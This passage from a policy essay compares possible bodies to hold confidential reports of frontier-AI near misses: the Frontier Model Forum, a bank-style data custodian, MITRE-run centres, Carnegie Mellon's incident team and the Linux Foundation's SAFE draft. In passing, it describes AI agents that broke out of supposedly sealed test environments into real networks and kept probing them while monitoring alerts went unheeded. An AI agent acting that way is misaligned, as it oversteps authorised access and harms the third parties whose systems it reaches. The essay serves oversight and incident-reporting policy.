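The summer of 2026 was a hard test of the existing arrangement. All four developers whose tests with Irregular went wrong belong to the Forum and could have used its channel, but Irregular says that it told them about the fault itself. The Forum may have helped in ways that nobody has made public. If so, its secrecy has kept it from offering the best evidence that it should take on the larger job.

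### How rival banks pool their losses

The best precedent for a steward owned by its reporters comes from banking. Twelve banks founded ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, in 2002 to pool data on operational losses, which come from causes such as fraud, failed computer systems, lawsuits and staff errors rather than from bad loans or falling markets. ORX is a non-profit association under Swiss law and now has more than 100 member banks and insurers, which report tens of thousands of losses a year.

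ORX members report each loss of €20,000 or more under a common standard, giving the amount, dates, line of business and type of event. They send these reports to a data custodian, which in ORX's early years was the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, so no bank handles a rival's raw file. The pooled records members receive include each loss's region and line of business but not the bank's name.

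In return, each bank can study rare and expensive events that it has never suffered, and compare its losses with those of its peers. ORX members must give data to get data. Regulators strengthened this incentive for years. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank that wanted to use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk had to include external loss data, and ORX was an obvious source.

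ORX shows that fierce competitors will report their own failures to a body they own, and keep doing so for decades. Like ORX, the Forum could use an outside firm as custodian. The firm could receive Alder's report, question the engineer and remove the identifying details before anyone from another member company, or even the Forum's own director, saw it.

Some of ORX's other advantages, such as the anonymity that comes from its size, would be much harder for the Forum to copy. A fraud loss at a retail bank in western Europe could have come from dozens of ORX members, while the Forum has only six members in total. Even in banking, anonymity fails for the most unusual events. A record of a €4.9 billion trading loss from January 2008 would identify Société Générale without naming it, because the bank announced that loss publicly. Most of the events that frontier developers most need to learn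 about from one another are unusual in this way.

ORX's main database is also about losses, so a near miss that cost nothing would not qualify. A bank has to record a loss in its accounts whether or not it belongs to ORX, and auditors can check the figure. Alder's open connection does not appear in any accounts. If Alder's managers left it out, the custodian would have no figure to compare with Alder's report and no reason to suspect anything was missing.

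For AI, the rule of giving data to get data could harm third parties. A bank denied ORX's data because it is outside the association loses a useful input to its risk model, but if the Forum withheld a warning about a vendor from a developer outside it, that developer's agents might break into a hospital's network. A steward for AI could reserve detailed analysis for contributors, but it would have to send urgent warnings to everyone at risk.

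### Outsiders, the public and members that leave

The Forum's membership is narrow partly by choice. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer almost a year behind the leaders could qualify. Several Chinese developers could plausibly meet that test, but all six members are American. Elon Musk's xAI is not a member either. In February the Forum announced plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing would help with warnings, but it would not give those developers a vote on how the Forum handled their reports.

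Some of the Forum's six member companies have financial ties to one another. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. All three investors also sell computing power to AI developers, including some of their competitors. A board member who learned of a serious near miss at another company could therefore be learning about a company that their own company competes with, sells to and has invested in.

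The public has no seat on the operating board. When the founders announced the Forum in 2023, they promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the director and the operating board. This makes it hard for outsiders to trust a reassuring notice. If three members reported the same dangerous fault and the Forum published only a mild reminder to check network settings, everyone who knew that the reminder understated the danger would work for the Forum or its members.

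Any member can also stop contributing. The agreement allows companies to share information but does not require them to, and the three-year commitment in the membership criteria covers funding and participation in the Forum's activities. A company could pay its fees, read everyone else's warnings and send none of its own. The nuclear industry's safety body, INPO, can put more pressure on its members because their insurer takes its ratings into account. The Forum has no comparable way to penalise members that withhold reports, and a director who answers to those members would find it awkward to introduce one.

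The Forum could reduce several of these weaknesses by appointing independent people to its board, publishing the number of reports it receives, and letting an auditor compare its notices with the original reports. Its members could adopt these measures without new legislation, but they could also reverse them, so the public would be relying on the companies' continued willingness to let outsiders examine them.

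### Antitrust

A steward owned by competitors has a legal problem that a government institute mostly avoids. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Exchanging information can be evidence of such an agreement, or can itself be unlawful because of its effects on competition. Along with safety lessons, Alder's report contains commercial secrets, perhaps including when Alder expects to finish testing its model. If the members discussed the report and all decided to delay their own agents until they had fixed the fault, a plaintiff could call that an agreement to restrict supply.

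In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for exchanges of price and cost information in health care, and for many years lawyers in other industries relied on it as a rough guide to what was safe. A third party had to run the exchange, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each published statistic, none could account for more than a quarter of it, and it had to be impossible to work out an individual provider's figures.

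The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. Justice officials considered it outdated, partly because modern software can extract competitive information from old or aggregated data. Such exchanges did not become illegal, but companies that met the conditions could no longer count on the agencies not to challenge their exchanges.

The old conditions would have suited frontier AI badly anyway, because safety reports differ from price surveys. At least five of the six members would have had to contribute to every finding. The fault at Irregular affected only four developers, so a finding based on their reports would not have met the conditions. An urgent warning also could not have waited the required three months.

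Cybersecurity offers more helpful precedents. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That October, the Justice Department told the company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a planned platform for members to share such information anonymously. The Forum could ask for a similar letter about sharing reports of near misses. But the letter would state only the Department's intentions, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

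Chatbot subscribers have already sued AI companies over their leaders' public statements, which are less private than incident reports. On 18 September 2026, they brought a case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought that safety work need not wait for one.

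Three of the four defendants belong to the Forum, but the suit does not concern the Forum, and the claims against the defendants are only allegations. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous. If public remarks can lead to a lawsuit, a plaintiff would be far more interested in the minutes of a private meeting about whose model is safe to release.

Meserole asked in June for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November also favoured guidance and opposed a formal exemption. Guidance is probably enough for the kind of arrangement ORX suggests, in which a custodian handles the reports and recipients see only technical lessons. It would be less reassuring if the companies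 met to decide together how to respond.

### The White House accord and a plan for self-regulation

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name someone to oversee it. The accord allows for the steps to become law later.

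The accord would not create a steward. Its audit reports go to each company's own directors, so a fault that two companies shared could appear in two reports that nobody compared. Its signatories also differ from the Forum's members. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are Forum members, and xAI and Nvidia, which are not. Amazon and Microsoft are Forum members but did not sign. Better internal controls should still help a steward, because an engineer can't report a near miss that nobody has noticed.

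A more ambitious plan was already under discussion when the companies signed. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight.

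Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a federal role. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the government. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan, according to Li's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

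The new Authority would write the rules for reporting safety and security incidents, support outside testing before release, and certify auditors. Li also reports that the Authority's founders did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, and that some people in the industry feared the standards would shut out competitors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had not decided what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

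Those powers would determine whether the Authority could also be a steward. FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it. An AI body with similar powers could deal with a company that hid a serious incident, which the Forum cannot do. But Alder's engineer would then be describing a manager's mistake to an organisation that could punish Alder for it. Without such powers, the Authority would have much the same problems as the Forum, except that three companies would be in charge at first instead of six.

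In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Steele discusses regulation as a whole, but collecting near-miss reports could be one such narrow role. The companies could let the Authority set and enforce standards while the Forum, or a custodian working for it, received the confidential reports. They would then need a rule against passing identifiable reports between the two bodies. Because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would help run both, someone else would have to enforce that rule.

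## The case for a federally funded research centre

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) could serve as the outside party that the developers' own bodies lack. An FFRDC is a research organisation that a university, a non-profit or a separate unit of a company runs for a federal agency under a long-term agreement. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs six, for sponsors that include the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the tax authorities. The main reason to consider such a centre to hold reports of AI near misses is that competing airlines and carmakers already give MITRE data they would not show one another.

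### Rules that mostly suit a steward

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's procurement rulebook, contains the rules for these centres. The Trump administration is rewriting it, and nearly all agencies already work from the new text, *FAR Overhaul*. But the government did not formally propose the part on research centres until 18 September 2026, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

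An agency may sponsor a centre only to meet a special long-term research need that existing government and contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. The centre gets unusual access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data. In exchange, it must work in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and never use its access to compete with private companies. The sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the agency must review whether it still needs the centre, whether anyone else could do the work, and whether the centre has stayed objective.

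Alder's lawyers would like most features of a federally funded research centre. The centre could not use Alder's report to build a competing model, and it would not depend on developers' fees. Many of its staff would hold security clearances that a charity's analysts would probably lack. The staff would not be civil servants, so a new administration could not replace the director as easily as it can replace the head of a government institute.

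Lawyers would also worry about the centre's duty to "fully disclose its affairs" to its sponsor, because the regulation does not specify whether those affairs include other companies' confidential files. A sponsor that read the phrase broadly could ask for Alder's original report. MITRE's arrangements with airlines and carmakers show that an agency can accept a narrower reading, but an AI steward would need that limit in writing before it received any reports.

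A sponsoring agency could act without a new statute. To found a centre, or change an existing centre's basic mission, it must confirm that no alternative would meet its needs, publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action, inform the White House science office and get approval from the agency's head. A new centre funded with defence money also requires a report to Congress and a 60-day wait. These steps could take months, whereas CISA has spent years on its cyber-reporting rule. But it could become harder to show that no alternative would do if the developers' new Standards Authority or a charity were already collecting reports by then.

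### Airline data in ASIAS

The FAA started Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007. ASIAS collects data from whole companies, whereas NASA's reporting system relies on individuals to report what they saw. According to ASIAS, its non-public sources include digital flight data, safety reports from flight crews and maintenance staff, and data from air traffic controllers. MITRE combines these sources with public records on traffic, weather and flight procedures.

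The FAA pays for the programme, and MITRE holds the airlines' data under agreements with each operator. MITRE removes identifying details and then pools the data, according to NBAA, the American business aviation association. An executive board with members from government and industry directs the studies. An airline therefore has to trust a board that includes its regulator, but the regulator cannot simply tell MITRE to search one carrier's records.

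The FAA sees pooled findings and has promised to use ASIAS information only for safety, not for punishment. The separation seems to be real, since the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the programme in 2013 because FAA inspectors had so little access to it. Airlines would probably find that limited access reassuring.

In April 2019, ASIAS had 47 airlines, 88 business aircraft operators, 12 universities, five manufacturers and two maintenance organisations as participants (NBAA, 2019). The business operators joined later than the airlines. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes the first of them joining after an eight-month recruiting effort and after seeing how well the methods had worked for airlines.

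The programme's first study examined terrain warnings, the cockpit alarms that sound when an aircraft is getting too close to the ground. An airline that looks only at its own alarms may blame its crews. If crews from several airlines get the same alarm in the same place, the approach route is a likelier cause. A steward would make the same inference about Alder's vendor. MITRE finished the study in 2008, and the next year the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, adopted three safety measures based on it, according to ASIAS's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing*. Since 2010 airlines have also been able to compare their performance with a de-identified average.

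The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but ASIAS deserves only limited credit because it completed its first study at the end of that period. Flight Safety Foundation describes ASIAS as an offshoot of the safety team's earlier work. Airlines and the FAA had therefore spent about a decade solving safety problems together before the airlines handed over this much data. By contrast, frontier developers and the US government have spent much of 2026 in court.

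### Carmakers' data in PARTS

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can fine carmakers and order recalls, convened the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) with MITRE in 2018. Eight carmakers joined at the start, and NHTSA lists 13 that have contributed data over the years, including Tesla, Toyota and Volkswagen.

NHTSA has funded the partnership from its research budget, and the carmakers contribute data and their specialists' time. The carmakers tell MITRE which safety features each car has, NHTSA supplies police crash reports, and MITRE matches the two sets of records.

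For automatic emergency braking, the analysts count how often cars with the system hit the vehicle ahead (*a*) and how often another vehicle hit them from behind (*b*). The second count approximates how much the cars were driven, because a car's own brakes do little to prevent those crashes. If *c* and *d* are the same two counts for cars without the system, the estimated reduction in crashes is 1 − (*a*/*b*)/(*c*/*d*). For example, if cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so only 51 times, the reduction is 49%. The real analysis also adjusts for differences such as the driver's age and the weather.

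That was the actual result of the first study, in 2022, for cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking. Cars with the warning alone had 16% fewer such crashes, according to MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024). Business Wire reported that the study covered 47 million vehicles and 12 million crashes in 13 states. A second study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and found reductions of up to 52% in newer models, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025).

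PARTS also reported that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9% (MITRE, 2025). A carmaker acting alone would have had little reason to publicise that figure while selling the feature.

Only MITRE sees every carmaker's raw data. A participating company can compare its own cars with the combined average but does not learn how any particular rival did, and NHTSA receives the combined results too. Companies can choose which studies to contribute to. Carmakers and NHTSA share control through a governance board and design the analysis together. A General Motors engineer and an NHTSA official co-chaired the methods group for PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025).

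PARTS is encouraging for AI because it shows that a small group of rivals will share data through MITRE even when their regulator takes part. Nine carmakers joined the second study, not many more than the half-dozen frontier AI developers. But the carmakers were anonymous because each percentage covered millions of cars. A steward for AI could not conceal a single incident, such as Alder's open connection, by averaging it with a million others.

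The carmakers also did not have to report their own mistakes to PARTS. A list of which cars have automatic brakes does not show whether a manager ignored a warning, and a separate law already requires carmakers to tell NHTSA about safety defects. ASIAS is closer to what an AI steward needs, because its data include crews' own accounts of things that went wrong. PARTS is also too slow to be a model for urgent warnings, because it published its first results four years after it formed.

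### AI incident work at MITRE and Carnegie Mellon

MITRE has already tried something similar for AI. In October 2024, its Center for Threat-Informed Defense launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative after working with more than 15 companies. MITRE (2024) presented it as a fast, protected way to share information about attacks or accidents involving AI systems. Trusted contributors submit incidents and receive anonymised data on incidents reported by others (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024).

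The initiative came out of cybersecurity. Its reports use STIX, a standard format for describing cyber threats, and cover details such as which AI system the incident affected, who attacked it and how the victim noticed. Alder could describe its open connection in this format, but would have to leave the attacker out. The initiative also grew around ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems, and most of the relevant experience is with such attacks rather than with agents that escape from tests.

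By May 2025 the work was continuing under a new annual programme. Sundar (2025) wrote that 16 member organisations had supported the 2024 programme and that the 2025 one would identify emerging AI security incidents. But the initiative did not become the place where frontier developers took their problems in the summer of 2026.

The initiative sits in MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is funded by member companies and is not one of MITRE's federally funded centres. The procurement rules require each federally funded centre's agreement to bar it from competing for federal contracts, but they exempt the centre's parent organisation and the parent's other subsidiaries. A developer that trusts MITRE because of these rules would therefore have to check which part of MITRE it was signing with.

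The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has a team that analyses and responds to AI threats and security incidents. The university set up this AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in November 2023, according to its announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The institute had relevant experience, having created the first computer emergency response team in 1988 after a self-spreading program disabled thousands of machines on the early internet.

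AISIRT was still operating in July 2026, when the institute helped launch FLARE-AI, an open-source site where anyone can report a flaw in an AI system. The site turns the user's answers into a standard report, which the user can send to developers, government agencies or independent bodies. If the user chooses the institute, AISIRT and its older sister team review the report and, if necessary, contact every affected vendor. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find a flaw often tell only one company, without checking whether others share it.

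The institute would have known what to do about the fault at Irregular, since it routinely finds the other customers of a faulty supplier. It is less suited to keeping Alder's secrets. The older team normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. That deadline puts useful pressure on companies that ignore a problem, but it would discourage companies from volunteering near misses.

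### The scare over the CVE list

MITRE also runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly known software flaw an identification number so that people fixing it know they mean the same one. NIST's National Vulnerability Database builds on the CVE list. A single agency, CISA, funds the CVE programme.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would run out the next day. CISA used an option to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026. The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million. Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said that money had never been the problem and called the episode a "contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved before the contract lapsed.

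Hartman's account is not much more reassuring for an institution that hopes to hold near-miss reports. If it is right, paperwork at a single agency was enough to make security teams around the world prepare for a shutdown. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that others began to build substitutes. The EU also launched its own vulnerability database.

The funding has since become more secure. The trade publication CSO reported that the CVE board heard on 21 January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CISA had reportedly moved the programme from discretionary to protected budget status. But according to daily.dev's summary of the CSO article, the new contract remained opaque even to board members, so they could not check how long the funding would stay secure.

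Congress then considered writing the arrangement into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposed addition to the 2027 defence bill, and at the end of June the House Rules Committee cleared an amendment on the programme for consideration, according to the security company runZero. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that CISA officials saw some value in a legal basis but warned against rigid rules. Such a law could make the programme much harder to drop, but it would also confirm the programme's dependence on CISA. CISA wants to keep its role, and Andersen argues in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that it should. In September the agency was still directing the programme's future, with a plan to improve its data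 quality. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that outside experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to judge any improvement.

A similar scare would do more damage to a confidential steward. Outsiders can copy the public CVE list and continue the work, but nobody could do that with Alder's report. The analyst who had spoken to Alder's engineer might also have found another job before the sponsor resolved the contract. MITRE announced more than 400 layoffs in Virginia in 2025 after the administration cancelled some of its contracts.

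### Neutrality towards developers, foreigners and the public

The choice of sponsor matters most for developers already in dispute with the government. The Software Engineering Institute's primary sponsor is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who is also designing the federal reporting process. Anthropic would be reporting its monitoring failures to an institute that answers to an official of the department that designated the company a supply-chain risk. Michael might never ask to see the report, and the university might refuse if he did, but Anthropic's lawyers could not count on either.

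MITRE has a wider range of sponsors, so a quarrel with one of them would endanger it less, but it still depends on the federal government as a whole. If a model nearly caused an accident while the armed forces were using it, and the lesson reflected badly on the Pentagon, the MITRE analyst writing the notice would know that the Pentagon sponsors one of MITRE's centres. MITRE has little reason to protect a developer's reputation, which is the Forum's problem, but it has some reason to protect an agency's. The public would need to be able to check for both kinds of bias.

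Foreign developers would have even less reason to take part. A Chinese company is unlikely to describe its weaknesses to a contractor for American defence and intelligence agencies, and France's Mistral might hesitate too. MITRE faced a milder version of this problem in aviation, when governments and airlines in the Asia Pacific region wanted to pool their safety data. According to MITRE, the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit with members in more than 150 countries, wrote the rules governing the data while MITRE did the technical work.

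An AI steward could divide the job in the same way, with an international body deciding who sees what and an American centre analysing the reports. That might be enough for European firms, but probably not for Chinese ones, because an American contractor would still hold the files.

### Several sponsors or a longer contract

Supporters can reply that a careful agreement would deal with much of this. The procurement rules allow several agencies to sponsor one centre. NIST would be a reasonable choice to lead them, since it cannot fine developers and already sponsors a cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs. The Energy Department could contribute money and scientific staff, so that the work would not stop if one agency missed a payment.

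More sponsors would protect the centre's budget better than its independence. One agency has to be the primary sponsor, and its head decides whether to continue the sponsorship. NIST also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls that Michael has threatened to use. Adding the Energy Department as a junior partner would not make NIST any more separate from the part of Commerce that administers those controls.

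A change of sponsor could be worse for developers than a closure. An agency that withdraws must give other agencies that use the centre a chance to take over, and the regulation does not cover what happens to confidential files. Alder might report to a centre sponsored by NIST and find three years later that the Pentagon had become its sponsor. The sponsoring agreement could prevent that by requiring the centre to return or destroy identifiable reports before any transfer, unless the company that sent them agreed to the new sponsor. This clause would fit naturally in the plans for an orderly ending that the agreement must already include.

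A longer contract would help analysts plan their work and give developers time to get to know them. But it would need renewing at least every five years, its funding would still depend on an annual vote, and the government can generally end contracts early for its own convenience. The centre could also accept work from organisations outside the federal government, but only with the sponsor's permission. A charitable foundation could then pay for some of the analysis, which might keep the team together during a funding gap.

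## The case for a standards body or open-source foundation

Standards bodies and open-source foundations rarely depend on a single government sponsor, because their members fund them. Engineers from rival companies already meet on their committees to agree on technical rules. If such a body held the reports, it could turn their lessons into specifications and tests that developers apply to their own systems, instead of notices that they might file and forget.

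At a typical standards body, a member proposes a piece of work, a committee of volunteers drafts it, other members comment, and the body publishes the result once the committee reaches consensus. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest, so one company can't veto a standard but a determined group can delay it. An ISO standard usually takes about three years. Open-source foundations, which host freely available software and specifications, tend to move faster and give more influence to the people who do the work. In an AI security group at OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, anyone who contributes effort can take part, and some contributors earn the right to edit its documents or direct its agenda.

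Accidents have often led to standards. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote boiler rules, and within about a decade the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had published a code that other states could adopt. In AI, Alder's open connection could lead to an automatic test that checks for outside connections before every run. Other developers could use the test without learning much about Alder, because a test reveals less about its origin than a written account does.

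### The SAFE draft

The most developed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts the Linux operating system and many other open-source projects, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote it with other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Nvidia had launched the alliance eight days before the draft appeared.

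Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of incident that SAFE's members would have to report: an AI system getting into another organisation's system without authorisation, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also have to report "certain near misses", so Alder's duty would depend on which ones the final text includes. A mistaken belief that a test was a simulation "does not remove the duty to report it", so the four developers that used Irregular would have had to report their incidents.

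Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

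The timetable puts the people affected first, perhaps because Hugging Face, one of the drafters, had just been a victim. Under this timetable, OpenAI could not have waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal. The duty to report is also firmer than anything in the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement.

A reporting deadline helps only if someone recognises an event that must be reported. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on Saturday 27 June. If the four business days had run from then, OpenAI would have had to report to SAFE by 2 July, two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. But the staff on call let the test continue, so they probably would not have thought there was anything to report.

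SAFE would ask for far more evidence than a pilot gives NASA. Members would preserve prompts, logs, credentials, model versions, records of who approved what, and a full timeline, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation*. Reviewers would ask whether a cloud, testing or data supplier had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on, which could have led them to Irregular. The remedies suggested in the draft for agents that accidentally get into real systems include blocking outgoing network connections by default and an independent check that the test environment is sealed, either of which might have prevented Alder's near miss.

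Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows the model of NASA's aviation reporting system. He compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and it can record what the model does. But NASA's system relies mainly on what pilots and other workers write, while flight recorders mostly help accident investigators. Recordings would make SAFE's analysis more reliable, because an engineer's memory can be wrong, but they would also make reports harder to de-identify. An analyst can remove Alder's name from a log, but a rival might still recognise Alder's model from the way it writes or the tools it uses.

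### Enforcement and observers

Under the draft, SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls, without assigning blame or imposing penalties. This approach would not cover intentional or criminal conduct. NASA makes a similar distinction by passing reports of crimes to the authorities, but the distinction could be harder to make in AI. The manager who let Alder's test continue acted intentionally, in a sense, and an engineer would want to know in advance whether SAFE would treat that as a mistake or as misconduct.

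Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", with no power to steer an investigation or soften a finding. This would help keep an agency from protecting its own reputation. But if observers could see identifiable reports, a prosecutor or an export-control official could still learn from Alder's file. The final rules would need to limit observers to de-identified findings, or at least exclude enforcement agencies from members' discussions of individual cases.

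SAFE also has no safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties for those who report in good faith. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". It points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that a member preserves for SAFE. SAFE's drafters could not have fixed this by themselves, because a private foundation cannot grant immunity. They are relying on cybersecurity teams' existing habit of exchanging information about threats. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But he said this in the proposal's first days, and security teams mostly exchange information about attackers. Their companies' lawyers may be more wary of a full record of the company's own mistakes.

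### Who has joined

The Linux Foundation announced on 2 September that it was taking over the alliance from Nvidia, and issued a formal release on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Nvidia stepped back so that no single vendor would steer the group, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments that month. As of early December, SAFE appears to remain a proposal, with no published charter and no named custodian for the reports.

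The alliance grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 within eight days. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that members included BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa, and that Amazon and Microsoft were contributing software. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the four developers whose tests with Irregular went wrong, had not joined. In September, The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* listed France's Mistral as a member and said OpenAI and Anthropic still had not joined. Neither seems to have announced joining since.

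Those companies do not seem to object to the Linux Foundation as a host. OpenAI and Anthropic helped found the Agentic AI Foundation there, with support from Google, to develop common infrastructure for agents. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from a group of companies including all three. They also back Akrites, a Linux Foundation project for handling security flaws in open-source software. If the three companies joined SAFE, they would be working with an organisation they already know and help fund.

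Even without the three companies, SAFE could collect reports that most other candidates would miss, because its members include banks, payment firms and other businesses that use agents every day. Uber, for example, runs its monitoring system across more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to SiliconANGLE. A report of a fault in ordinary use could come from any of more than 100 organisations, so removing names would protect the source much better than it can among half a dozen developers. Users could also report faults that a developer had not noticed or had chosen not to mention. But a bank cannot report near misses that happen while OpenAI is training an unreleased model, and those may matter most.

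### Dues, drafters and the boiler case

The Linux Foundation is a trade association under US tax law, like the Frontier Model Forum. Each of its top-tier corporate members has long paid $500,000 a year and appoints a director. The foundation's larger projects usually have their own budgets and charters, and often reserve board seats for the companies that pay most. With hundreds of members and many projects, the foundation could probably survive the loss of any one sponsor. SAFE might be less secure, because losing one sponsor would do more harm to a project that depended on five or six large members.

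The Linux Foundation has promised that SAFE will be neutral and that no vendor or part of the industry will control its findings. The draft calls for independent governance that represents the whole field. But without a charter, outsiders can't tell who would choose the reviewers, whether a company would have to withdraw from a case involving its customer, or how to challenge a finding.

Those details matter because most of the drafters have something to sell. Nvidia supplies chips to nearly every frontier developer and has invested in several of them. It also gave the alliance OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can see and do. CrowdStrike and Cisco sell security products. If Alder's engineer describes a procedural slip, a reviewer from a security company might honestly conclude that Alder needed better monitoring software, because that is the remedy the reviewer knows best. SAFE would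 then be recommending its drafters' products to the whole industry. Vendors know a lot about these failures, and a panel without them would be weaker, but they should not have a majority on it.

The alliance also takes a side in the policy dispute over open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Nvidia launched it to promote open research and to win regulatory support for these models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes the alliance calling them "defensive assets, not liabilities". The Linux Foundation, SAFE's new host, took much the same view in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed a related industry letter, although they mostly offer closed models. Anthropic did not sign, and it could reasonably ask whether SAFE would publish a serious failure of an open model as readily as one of Claude's.

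A member of a standards committee can use it to harm a rival. In 1971 the small American company Hydrolevel was selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the boiler code. McDonnell & Miller arranged for an inquiry to ASME, and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a reply suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though the society had not known about the scheme.

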